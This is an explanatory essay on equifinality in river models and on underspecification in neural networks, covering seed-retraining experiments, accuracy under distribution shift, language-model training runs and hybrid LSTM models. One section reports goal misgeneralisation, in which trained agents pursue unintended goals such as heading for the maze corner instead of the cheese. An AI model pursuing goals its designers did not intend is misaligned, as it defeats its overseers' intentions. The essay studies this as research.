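The next storm does not distinguish the two runs, because both stores are now full. Evaporation takes 25 mm from each, leaving room for 25 mm. A correctly gauged storm of 45 mm then sends 20 mm to the river in both runs. The runs produce different river flows only after a drought long enough to empty both stores.

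| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the store | 30 mm | 40 mm |
| Multiplier for the first storm | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Runoff, first storm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| Runoff, second storm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| Runoff from 50 mm of rain after the drought | 20 mm | 10 mm |

Run A is the better model if the gauge measured the first storm correctly, and run B is better if the gauge missed 10 mm of rain. Another storm on dry soil would not show which run is better if the modeller gave that storm its own rainfall multiplier.

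Real models have longer chains of this kind. Beven gives the example of a model that produces too little discharge as a catchment wets up after a dry season. A program allowed to adjust the rainfall increases it for those storms. This improves the discharge but can leave too much water in the simulated soil, so the program then has to reduce the rainfall in later storms. The corrections look like a record of gauge errors but may have little to do with them.

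In 2009, Thyer and colleagues used a separate rainfall multiplier for each storm on real data. Beven reports that the multipliers ranged from 0.5 to more than 3, which, taken literally, means that some storms brought half the recorded rain and others more than three times as much. Beven considers this physically unrealistic and thinks the multipliers compensated for faults in the model's structure as well as errors in the data. He adds that this compensation depends on timing, because correcting one storm changes the state of the soil before the next, and that a single score for the whole record loses much of this information.

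### When conditions change

Runs A and B agreed until the soil became drier than it was before the second storm. Equally good parameter sets can diverge in the same way when hydrologists use a calibrated model to study a different climate. *Transferability and parameter uncertainty of hydrological models* (2015) found that the spread among such sets grew as rainfall departed further from that of the calibration years. The choice of calibration years generally contributed more than equifinality to the uncertainty in future mean discharge. For rare extremes, equifinality contributed more, provided the calibration years had included enough variation in climate. Equifinality is therefore a greater concern for someone designing a flood wall than for someone planning a reservoir for an average year.

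*How do hydrologic modeling decisions affect the portrayal of climate change impacts?* compared this spread with the effect of choosing a different model. For some processes, how the researchers estimated the parameters mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Parameter sets with similar scores but quite different values gave very different projections of how the catchments would behave. A climate study that runs several models with one calibrated parameter set each can therefore miss a large part of the uncertainty.

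The only way to find out whether two models diverge under new conditions is to run both of them, because comparing their parameter values can mislead. The ecological study *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) fitted 500 models to each of several records of species' abundance, and the fits looked equally good. In one record with three species, two models had very similar parameter values, with a correlation of 0.9, but their forecasts for two of the species were quite different after only three time steps. Two other models had very different values, with a correlation of −0.25, and made similar forecasts.

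Sometimes the forecasts barely depend on the ambiguous parameters. On the Afon Gwy, the starting chemistry and the assumed acid deposition influenced MAGIC's output more than the processes inside the model did. *Predictive Capability in Estimating Changes in Water Quality* (Page, Beven and Whyatt, 2004) therefore repeated the work and treated the deposition as uncertain too. The range of predictions hardly changed, because the measurements constrained the accepted runs so tightly. This result is reassuring only if the constraint was justified, and the researchers discuss whether the data had constrained the model too much.

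### Would better measurement end the problem?

Many hydrologists would say that this problem is temporary. As instruments improve, they expect to learn which processes operate in a catchment and roughly what the parameter values should be. Modellers could then start from a narrow range for each parameter and use ordinary statistical methods to refine the estimates. On this view, it would be a mistake to abandon those methods because data are scarce.

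In the manifesto, Beven anticipates the objection and calls it "arguably, a delusion" for simulation. He argues that hydrologists cannot yet confirm even a catchment's water balance by measurement without significant uncertainty. The water balance is only the requirement that rain equal the sum of discharge, evaporation and the change in stored water. If the measurements are too poor to check that, they are unlikely to fix the parameters of a detailed model. Modellers can still get a unique answer by assuming which structure, parameter values and errors are plausible, but then the uniqueness comes from the assumptions.

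Satellite data do not obviously change this. In his 2001 lecture, Beven notes that satellites measure radiation, and estimating soil moisture or evaporation from it requires another model with uncertain parameters. Except in unusual circumstances, satellites also detect only conditions near the surface, while much of the water that reaches a river travels underground.

This argument depends on what instruments can do, so better ones could weaken it. Beven describes equifinality as a failure to decide between models using the available data, and accepts that new kinds of data might rule some of them out. In the lecture he leaves open whether new measurement techniques might one day make an analysis like GLUE unnecessary. But in 2026 he was still complaining that hydrologists cannot properly observe most processes at the scales they want to predict.

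Beven fully concedes the objection for real-time forecasting. A flood forecaster compares the model with the river gauge every few hours and corrects it, a practice called data assimilation. If run B began to predict too little water after the drought, the forecaster would see the river rising faster than predicted and adjust the next forecast, whether the error came from the store or the rainfall. Beven agrees that the aim in this case is the best forecast with an estimate of its uncertainty, which does not require a realistic picture of the catchment. An engineer who asks how the same river will behave in 2070 cannot correct the model this way, because there are no gauge readings from 2070.

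## What changes when the same network is trained again from another random seed?

Hydrologists find equally good parameter sets by drawing values at random and keeping those that fit. Machine-learning researchers instead retrain the network from another random seed and compare the results, because with millions of weights practically every random draw gives a useless network. D'Amour and colleagues did this in 2020 with networks for photographs, text and medical records. Their experiments are the founding evidence for underspecification, although the networks are old and mostly small by the standards of 2026.

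### How the experiments worked

In each experiment, they trained the network several times on the same data, changing something minor each time, usually the seed. They then confirmed that the resulting networks had nearly the same held-out performance, so all of them could count as members of the near-optimal set. Finally, they gave the networks a stress test, which evaluates them on inputs chosen to probe a required behaviour that held-out performance does not measure.

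Any two networks will differ a little on any test, so D'Amour and colleagues made three checks before attributing variation in stress-test performance to underspecification. First, they compared the size of that variation with the variation in held-out performance, or with the differences between network designs. Second, they checked whether held-out performance predicted stress-test performance. If it did, a stricter standard of "equally good" would remove most of the variation. Third, they checked whether the differences were systematic, meaning larger or more patterned than chance errors on a limited number of test cases would produce.

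For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection (pretraining), and trained it further on ImageNet in 30 separate runs (fine-tuning). The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with the strongest level of artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

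| Test | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiTs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Held-out accuracy did not noticeably predict which networks were most accurate on the pixelated pictures, though a weak correlation could easily go unnoticed with only 50 networks.

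The ObjectNet results are less dramatic. The spread in accuracy was two to five times that on the ordinary pictures, and among the BiTs, held-out accuracy partly predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Still, the networks' accuracies differed by more than chance errors would explain on ObjectNet, but not on the ordinary pictures. Two ResNets gave different labels to 25% of the ordinary pictures in ObjectNet's categories and to 51% of the ObjectNet photographs. This increase is partly because networks that are wrong more often have more chances to disagree.

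### Patients, pronouns and genes

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks from different random seeds to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The networks' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that allowed for this gave a probability of 0.007 that chance would produce so large a difference. For two of the networks, predicted risks matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but the match differed markedly between them on the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer different numbers of people depending on the seed.

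A similar experiment with ten networks that classify skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but for three of the four types tested, sampling noise could explain the variation. For the fourth, the probability of seeing at least that much variation by chance was 0.03. In four tests, at least one probability that low occurs by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

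The kidney experiment tested whether networks relied on one wrong cue, the hospital's testing routine. Fifteen networks used the records of patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict whether a patient would suffer acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra ones for patients who already need close watching, so the time of a test and the other tests ordered with it reflect how the hospital works as well as the state of the kidneys. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day, and in a second version also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks had scored between 34.6 and 36.6 before these changes, and afterwards their scores fell and spread further apart.

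These fifteen networks included five of each of three designs, so they differed in more than their seeds. But two networks of the same design, which differed only in seed, also responded very differently. One changed its predicted risks far more than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one network were for different patients or at different moments from those that flipped in the other.

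For language, the researchers used BERT, a network with 340 million parameters that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting networks did this about equally well, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and people's. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking", and repeated this for many occupations. A network that ignores gender should give both pairs the same similarity. The researchers correlated each network's gaps with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. Across the 100 networks, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. (It measures how closely the gaps follow the employment figures, so a network with tiny gaps could still have a high one.)

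In a second task, the networks had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. The correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across seeds, about as wide a range as the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier research had found among models of different types. Held-out performance hardly predicted the correlation in either task, so a network did not need strong gender associations to do the task well.

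The 1,000 genetic risk scores described earlier are part of the same evidence, although they did not involve different seeds. A standard method of choosing the genetic variants did slightly better than random choice on British test participants, but no better on non-British ones.

### Do all the copies fail alike?

When training and use conflict, as with the doctors' ink marks described earlier, a retrained network should fail in the same way. A conflict therefore lowers the retrained networks' average score, whereas underspecification makes their scores vary from seed to seed.

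In a preliminary experiment, a kidney network trained without the time stamps performed just as well on held-out data. This suggests that the other networks didn't need to rely on hospital routine to perform as well as they did.

But the spread between seeds explains only a small part of most failures in the image experiments. Pixelation cut the ResNets' average accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation of their accuracy on pixelated images was 2.4 points. Keeping the best of 50 networks would have gained a few points, but even a ResNet two standard deviations above the average would have classified less than a quarter of these images correctly.

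The shared loss does not prove that there was a conflict, either, because all the copies had the same architecture and training method, which may lead every run to rely on one cue when another would predict the labels equally well. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tried to find such cues by training several networks together and adding a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same small changes in a picture. The networks then learned to use different features, including some that ordinary training had missed, and a few did better after a distribution shift. They write that different starting weights alone do not always produce significantly different networks.

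Retraining with new seeds therefore gives a minimum estimate of how much the set of near-optimal networks varies. D'Amour and colleagues say this about their own method, and expect that changing other settings would reveal a far larger set. Those settings also affect how much networks trained from different seeds differ. In experiments on small image collections, Heljakka and colleagues found that networks trained with smaller weight changes or more images per step tended to disagree less.

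### The objection from "accuracy on the line"

Held-out accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy after a shift, which we would not expect if underspecification were a general problem. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers that varied in design, training time and amount of data. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10 and its later imitation CIFAR-10.2, two collections of small pictures with the same categories, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%.

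Accuracy was usually lower under shift, but a model that did better on the ordinary data also did better on the shifted data, by a predictable amount. In these cases, a developer who wants accuracy after the shift can pick the model with the best held-out accuracy on the ordinary data.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Picture the cases of two classes as two round clouds of points, which a classifier separates with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their width by γ, and also displaces the centres in a random direction. With many input variables, a random direction is nearly certain to have almost no effect on any particular boundary. What remains is

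Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the rescaling, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an ordinary accuracy of 90% becomes about 82%, and 95% becomes about 88%.

This depends on the shift having nothing to do with the classifier. D'Amour and colleagues assumed the opposite in their random-feature analysis, where they chose a shift to damage one particular network. Miller and colleagues agree that the line can disappear if someone who knows the models chooses the shift. The two mathematical results are therefore compatible, but neither shows which kind of shift a new hospital or camera will bring.

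The experiments also conflict less than they appear to. The percentage of variance that a line accounts for is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error around the line to the total variance, much like the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. For the same errors, it is therefore higher when the models differ more from one another. Suppose a group of models has accuracies after the shift with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the typical error around the line is 1 point. The line then accounts for 99% of the variance. However, the line predicts no difference among models with equal held-out accuracy, so the errors of about 1 point are the differences that D'Amour and colleagues were looking for. When the errors around the line are small, these differences are small too, and the choice of seed matters much less than the choice between a weak model and a strong one.

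Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The most serious was in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where models predict whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on a hospital absent from the training data. The variation remained when the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so the random seed was not the only cause. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

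How well the line fits depends on the kind of shift, even when the shift is simple visual noise. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation when independent noise was added to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves.

Later research has qualified this claim. Teney and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy cannot identify the model that will do best after a shift unless the developer makes further assumptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested one such assumption, that the training labels are correct. When few labels were wrong, models with higher held-out accuracy again tended to be more accurate after a shift. When many were wrong, the relation reversed, and choosing the model with the highest held-out accuracy would have selected one of the worst for the new data. In the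 satellite images, the usual relation held if training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

The objection therefore holds for many image collections, but not for shifts like the one in Camelyon17. Without data from the new conditions, a developer has little way of knowing which case applies.

### An agent whose reward did not settle its goal

Retrained networks can also differ in the goals they pursue. In reinforcement learning, a program trains an agent by rewarding it for success. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained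 an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem, so it seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this result depended on the seed. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, which cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. A trained agent typically reached a goal in 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement.

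Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents again went to the gem. When the researchers made the line green, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed.

The likely explanation lies in how computers store colour. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can find a yellow line by its red values, its green values or both, and earn the same reward in training. An agent that uses only the red values cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red and a green line. The agents with a clear preference split roughly evenly between the two. The agents' preference between red and green lines accounted for 56%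 of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over a red line.

The seed also determined which mazes the agents trained in, so the starting weights may not explain all the differences. "Goal" is also too strong a word for a habit of detecting objects by one colour value. Still, the experiment isolates the problem. The reward could not distinguish between agents that later chose different objects, and a designer who trained only one agent would have had no sign that training could produce one that chose differently.

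Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent on average, a researcher who trains 100 agents has only about an 18% chance of seeing one.

### Language models trained more than once

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with current language models. Repeating a large model's pretraining on enormous amounts of text is expensive, so evidence about seeds comes mainly from smaller models. Their overall scores usually vary little between repeats. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only about 0.008 in the loss of five models with 300 million parameters. Changing just the starting weights, or just the order of the text, produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

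Overall scores also vary little between seeds at a larger model size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three models of 3 billion parameters each, trained from different seeds.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was largely consistent across seeds, and accuracy rose predictably with size. But pairs of runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, with a kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when all answers are identical. With four equally common answers, 0.5 would mean that two models choose the same one on about 62% of questions. These small models make many mistakes, so the figure may not apply to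 larger ones that answer most questions correctly. Two runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and their loss had jumped suddenly during training.

Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences in measures of gender bias. They attribute the differences mainly to small, unreliable tests, and doubt that the models' actual biases differed so much. Their caution also applies to similar comparisons, such as the one in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which measured human-like errors of judgement in models fine-tuned from three seeds. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and much stronger with another, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, varied somewhat less.

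Sometimes the seed determines whether a model has an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to turn statements into questions. In the invented example "The bird that can sing has eaten," the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to give "Has the bird that can sing eaten?", while a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary to give "Can the bird that sing has eaten?" Both rules give the same question for "The bird has eaten," and every question in the training data likewise fit both rules. After training, most of the 80 models with six layers applied the correct rule every time, but some never did. Smaller models, with three layers, mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. The larger models were more systematic, but they did not all learn the same rule.

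A larger model did remove the variation in another of their experiments. To avoid full pretraining, the researchers took finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the last layer at random and trained them further on news articles and some MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each size. The models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% on MMLU because it never learned to give a valid answer, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters learned to give valid answers. The split was not visible in the training losses of the smaller models, which formed a single smooth cluster.

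Zhao and colleagues use these results to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. The probability that a run succeeds may rise gradually with size, but someone who trains one model of each size sees a jump from failure to success. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds similar randomness during training in the Pythia models, the family that van der Wal and colleagues extended. An ability appears abruptly when the model learns which earlier words to draw on for the task, and when this happens varies by chance.

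Researchers repeat training less often as models get larger. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two collections of training text using five seeds each at 400 million parameters, but measured variation between seeds only for its smallest model because of the cost. The main experiments with the 3-billion-parameter models were run only once. The largest set of repeats that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten unreleased 7-billion-parameter models from a 2024 experiment. No developer appears to have published a comparable set for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered such an experiment infeasible.

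Researchers studying a frontier model are therefore studying one training run, and another run of the same program might have behaved differently. Developers can repeat fine-tuning more easily than pretraining, and sometimes this is enough to expose a mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) had compared training methods using single runs. When the fine-tuning was repeated with only the seed changed, the scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bars allowed for, and some of the differences it had reported were too small to mean anything. But repeating the fine-tuning does not vary what pretraining has already fixed. In the BERT experiments, networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to link pronouns to occupations with similar strength, and the differences between copies appeared only because the researchers had pretrained BERT five times.

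## Are neural networks that model rivers equifinal too?

Neural networks now often predict river discharge better than older models built from storage tanks. In his 2026 commentary, Beven says he recently heard the suggestion that optimised deep-learning models solve the equifinality problem, but he "cannot see how this can be the case". As far as he knows, nobody has yet tested such networks for equifinality in their weights or structures.

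Most of these networks are long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM processes weather data one day at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each day to the next. The hidden state lets rain from weeks ago affect the discharge predicted for today, much as a store does in GR4J. Researchers usually train one LSTM on hundreds of catchments together and give it fixed facts about each catchment, such as its slope and soil type.

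Conventional river models are equifinal partly because their equations are wrong. A neural network has no fixed equations, and with enough data it can approximate almost any relationship between weather and discharge. For this reason, Schmidt, Heße and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in applying machine learning models for hydrological inference*, thought it possible that machine learning would be less prone to equifinality.

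### Beven's argument

Beven objects that a network learns from the same rain gauges and discharge estimates as any other river model. Errors in these data can vary across the record, so the weights that fit one part best may not fit the next part best. He also suspects that networks owe some of their advantage to fitting errors that are consistent enough to learn. If a gauge misses part of every snowfall, for example, a network could learn to add the missing water.

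There is some evidence for this. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that forcing networks to conserve water appeared to reduce their overall skill, as one would expect if the rainfall and discharge records do not balance. But the effect seems modest. According to *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026), relaxing the water balance explains only a small part of the networks' lead over older models.

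Beven also asks why a network with so many weights shouldn't have other sets of weights that fit almost as well as the chosen one. Any network has such sets, if only because its neurons can be reordered without changing its output, so the question is whether any of them behave differently.

He also complains that many researchers still choose the weights by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency alone. A score that put more emphasis on low flows would favour other weights. Xia notes that the networks' lead over older models is not an artefact of the metric. That is a good reason to prefer networks, but it does not help in choosing between them.

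Finally, Beven points to the catchments where networks still fit poorly, which most papers hardly discuss. In dry regions, for instance, a few gauges cannot capture the pattern of the rain. He considers these catchments the most interesting, because hydrologists learn more from failures than from successes. The poor fits are good evidence that the networks are incomplete, but they are not evidence of equifinality, because a catchment where every model fails lacks the several acceptable models that equifinality requires.

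The argument makes equifinality in river networks likely. To demonstrate it, someone has to find networks that fit about equally well and compare them.

### Rain or wet soil?

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether machine learning can identify what makes floods large. They used 29,248 floods in 374 German catchments between 1950 and 2010. Their models predicted the size of each flood from fixed facts about the catchment and from the rain and snowmelt, soil moisture and temperature of the preceding days. They divided the floods into eight data sets by region and season, and fitted three kinds of model to each: a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a linear regression.

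Schmidt and colleagues measured how much each model relied on a predictor by shuffling that predictor's values among the floods and checking how much the error grew. The networks relied mostly on soil moisture, while the random forests and regressions relied mainly on precipitation and the fixed characteristics of the catchments. In all three methods, precipitation had less influence on flood size towards the north, where the land is flatter and rivers respond more slowly. But Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the methods differed too much to interpret the results in any more detail, and that equifinality exists in machine learning too.

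Their evidence has two weaknesses. First, the models were not equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may come from the worse models. The random forest did best on most of the data sets, and the regression was much less accurate on test data than on training data. Second, shuffling is hard to interpret when predictors are correlated, and theirs included rain averaged over several overlapping periods. In the earlier linear example, where x₁ always equals x₂, shuffling x₁ ruins the predictions of the model with weights (2, 0) but doesn't affect those of the model with weights (0, 2). Both models fit perfectly, so we can't tell from either ranking which predictor actually affects the output.

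Schmidt and colleagues compared different algorithms, which does not answer Beven's question about weights. They came close to answering it when they produced 336 candidate networks for each data set, with different layers and training settings, and collected those whose error was within 1% of the lowest, a sample of the near-optimal set. But they interpreted only the simplest of these, so they did not compare which predictors the others relied on.

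Chen, Mudd and Moulds (2025), in *Equifinality in River Discharge Prediction Revealed Through Explainable AI*, studied networks closer to those Beven has in mind. They trained LSTMs on British river basins, with descriptions of the terrain, land cover, soil and climate, and found that the networks reached similar accuracy by relying on different combinations of correlated features. Such correlations are common. In Britain, for example, steep catchments also tend to be wet, so a network could use either property to predict a fast response. De la Fuente, Bennett and colleagues likewise blame interdependent catchment characteristics, and the resulting equifinality, for failed attempts to link those characteristics to how rivers respond.

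However, Chen and colleagues published this as a conference abstract, with no numbers and no account of how the networks differed. If they gave each network different inputs, the result would show that several sets of inputs carry much the same information. If all the networks had the same inputs and design, the result would be the equifinality in weights that Beven expects.

### Can physical equations narrow the choice?

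One possible remedy is a hybrid model, which combines a network with the equations of a conceptual river model. If the equations constrain the network, fewer sets of weights should fit. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) tested how strong this constraint is. In its hybrids, an LSTM uses weather data to set new parameter values for the conceptual model every day, and the conceptual model then calculates the discharge.

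They compared three conceptual models on 671 British catchments, training on data from 1980 to 1997 and testing on data from 1998 to 2008. SHM is a conventional model with several stores, and Bucket has only one. Nonsense is deliberately wrong because rain enters the slow store that normally represents groundwater, then moves up through the soil before it reaches the river. The table gives the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency across the catchments.

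| Conceptual model | Fixed parameters | Parameters set daily by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |

An LSTM without any conceptual model scored 0.865, and no hybrid beat it. The hybrid version of Nonsense beat the conventional model with fixed parameters. In some catchments all three hybrids had nearly the same score.

For one of these catchments, the researchers worked out how the LSTM had made Nonsense fit. The model's soil store overflows when its contents exceed its capacity. The LSTM kept changing the capacity to match the contents, so any additional water ran straight out. The LSTM also largely bypassed the groundwater store, leaving, in effect, a single store with a delay. The equations still conserved water, but the model no longer worked as its diagram suggested.

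To measure this interference across all the catchments, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues calculated the entropy of the LSTM's hidden state,

H = −∫ p(h) log p(h) dh

where p(h) is the probability density of the hidden state h over the test period. Entropy is low when the hidden state varies little. They first tried the measure on artificial discharge generated from known equations. An LSTM attached to the true equations kept the parameters almost constant, at the correct values. LSTMs attached to wrong equations changed the parameters as the flow rose and fell, had higher entropy, and fitted the discharge practically as well.

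On the real catchments, the LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of cases, which suggests that the equations usually made its task harder. The SHM hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 of the 671 catchments.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues propose that entropy can help distinguish between equifinal models, but it is a poor guide to which one is physically right. In at least two thirds of the catchments, Nonsense had the lowest entropy of the hybrids, apparently because the LSTM could rearrange its stores so easily. They accept that low entropy does not make a model realistic, and advise modellers to inspect how the parameters change over time.

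These experiments varied the equations attached to the network and showed that very different structures can fit the same catchment about equally well, which is part of what Beven asked about. The researchers say equifinality was not a problem in the artificial tests, because the LSTM recovered the correct parameters when it had the true equations. But the wrong equations fitted the data practically as well, so the fit alone could not have identified the true ones.

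Xia's preprint describes another case in which models with different structures score almost equally. One model has 35 parameters per catchment, conserves water and uses no neural network in its daily calculations. In years held out from training, its median score was 0.863 on 602 British catchments, while two kinds of LSTM scored 0.869 and 0.862. On 593 catchments in the United States, it scored 0.765 and the LSTMs scored 0.751 and 0.754. The models could have similar medians without doing well in the same catchments or agreeing in a warmer climate. The result counts somewhat against Beven's suspicion that networks do well by fitting data errors. A water-conserving model with 35 parameters has less freedom to fit those errors, so the older models may have lacked some useful structure.

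### What do different seeds show?

The simplest way to vary only the weights is to retrain a network from another random seed. Researchers who model rivers do this, but often to average the results. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues trained each network in their artificial tests from five seeds and reported the average scores. Xia combined LSTMs from three seeds into ensembles, which slightly outperformed an ensemble of the process-based model. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of accuracy but hides the differences that Beven asks about.

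Climate researchers have published some of these differences for related networks. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) reports that a climate network with an LSTM component reached significantly different solutions depending on its starting weights. These researchers, too, averaged over seeds to compensate.

*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) gives more detail, for a network that simulates the atmosphere. The researchers trained it from four seeds, and the error in its long-term averages varied by less than 20% between them. When they prolonged the first stage of training, the error over five simulated years levelled off for all four seeds by the 20th pass through the data. But the worst error over 81 years kept growing, and for two seeds it exceeded 1.5 °C by the 120th pass. A developer who checked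 only the five-year error would have missed the growing long-term error. The finished networks, which also had a second stage of training, stayed stable in simulations of 1,000 years, so the difference between seeds was avoidable.

In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the random seed of a hybrid model of water and carbon covered just a narrow band of the possible answers. Inputs and model type matter too. When Varadharajan, Willard and Ciulla (2025) predicted water temperature in unmonitored American streams in *The case for using low-complexity models and ensembling approaches for hydrological predictions*, their best ensembles combined networks with different inputs, or different types of model.

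To test Beven's question directly, researchers could train many copies of one LSTM design on the same set of catchments, keep those with about the lowest error, and run them all on the same warmer weather. If the projections agreed closely, equifinality in the weights would matter little for such projections. If they diverged, a study that used a single LSTM would understate the uncertainty.

### When does it matter?

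For some uses, how a network arrives at its predictions doesn't matter. Beven's examples are continually corrected flood forecasts and filling gaps in a record. If a gauge failed for a month, the missing days come from the same river and usually from the same range of weather as the training data, so a good score on held-out data is directly relevant. Two equally accurate networks may still disagree about a particular day, which would matter if the decade's largest flood fell in that month.

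Predictions for changed conditions are less reliable. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, raised the temperature and potential evapotranspiration in several models. One LSTM trained on the Great Lakes region and another trained across the United States both projected unrealistically large losses of water under warming. A likely reason is that warm days in the historical record also tend to be sunny, and sunlight supplies much of the energy for evaporation. A network that relies on temperature does well on that record, but greenhouse warming raises the temperature without a matching increase in sunlight. The more varied data from across the United States improved the seasonal timing of the flows but did not correct the excessive losses. Other hydrologists have judged networks trained across a whole continent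 more favourably. The excessive losses are evidence of equifinality only if other, equally accurate networks avoid them.

Beven compares the case for adding physical equations to neural networks with an argument hydrologists made decades ago for physically based models. They expected that modellers could represent a changed catchment by adjusting physically meaningful parameters. In practice, the equations were not realistic enough, and modellers could not estimate the parameters with any certainty.

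Explanations can go wrong even if conditions stay the same. A hybrid model has stores with names such as "soil" and "groundwater", and researchers sometimes support their interpretation of a store by showing that its level follows independent measurements. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues warn against relying on this evidence alone, because the LSTM may have changed what the store does. In their hybrid version of Nonsense, the LSTM reset the capacity of the soil store every day, so a hydrologist would have been wrong to treat that capacity as a property of the soil.

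## What does keeping every model that passes, and rejecting the rest, justify?

A modeller who finds many parameter sets that fit can keep all of them and see what they predict. Hydrologists usually do this with GLUE, Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation, which Beven and Binley (1992) introduced in *The future of distributed models*. A GLUE study has seven steps:

1. Choose a model and a feasible range for each parameter.
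2. Draw many parameter sets at random from these ranges, usually with every value in a range equally likely.
3. Run the model with each set over the period of the record.
4. Score each run against the observations.
5. Reject the runs that fail a stated test. The others are behavioural.
6. Give each behavioural run a weight that reflects its score, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
7. Run the behavioural sets under the conditions of interest. For each day, sort their predictions from lowest to highest, add up the weights in that order, and read off the values at which the total reaches, say, 5% and 95%. These are the prediction limits.

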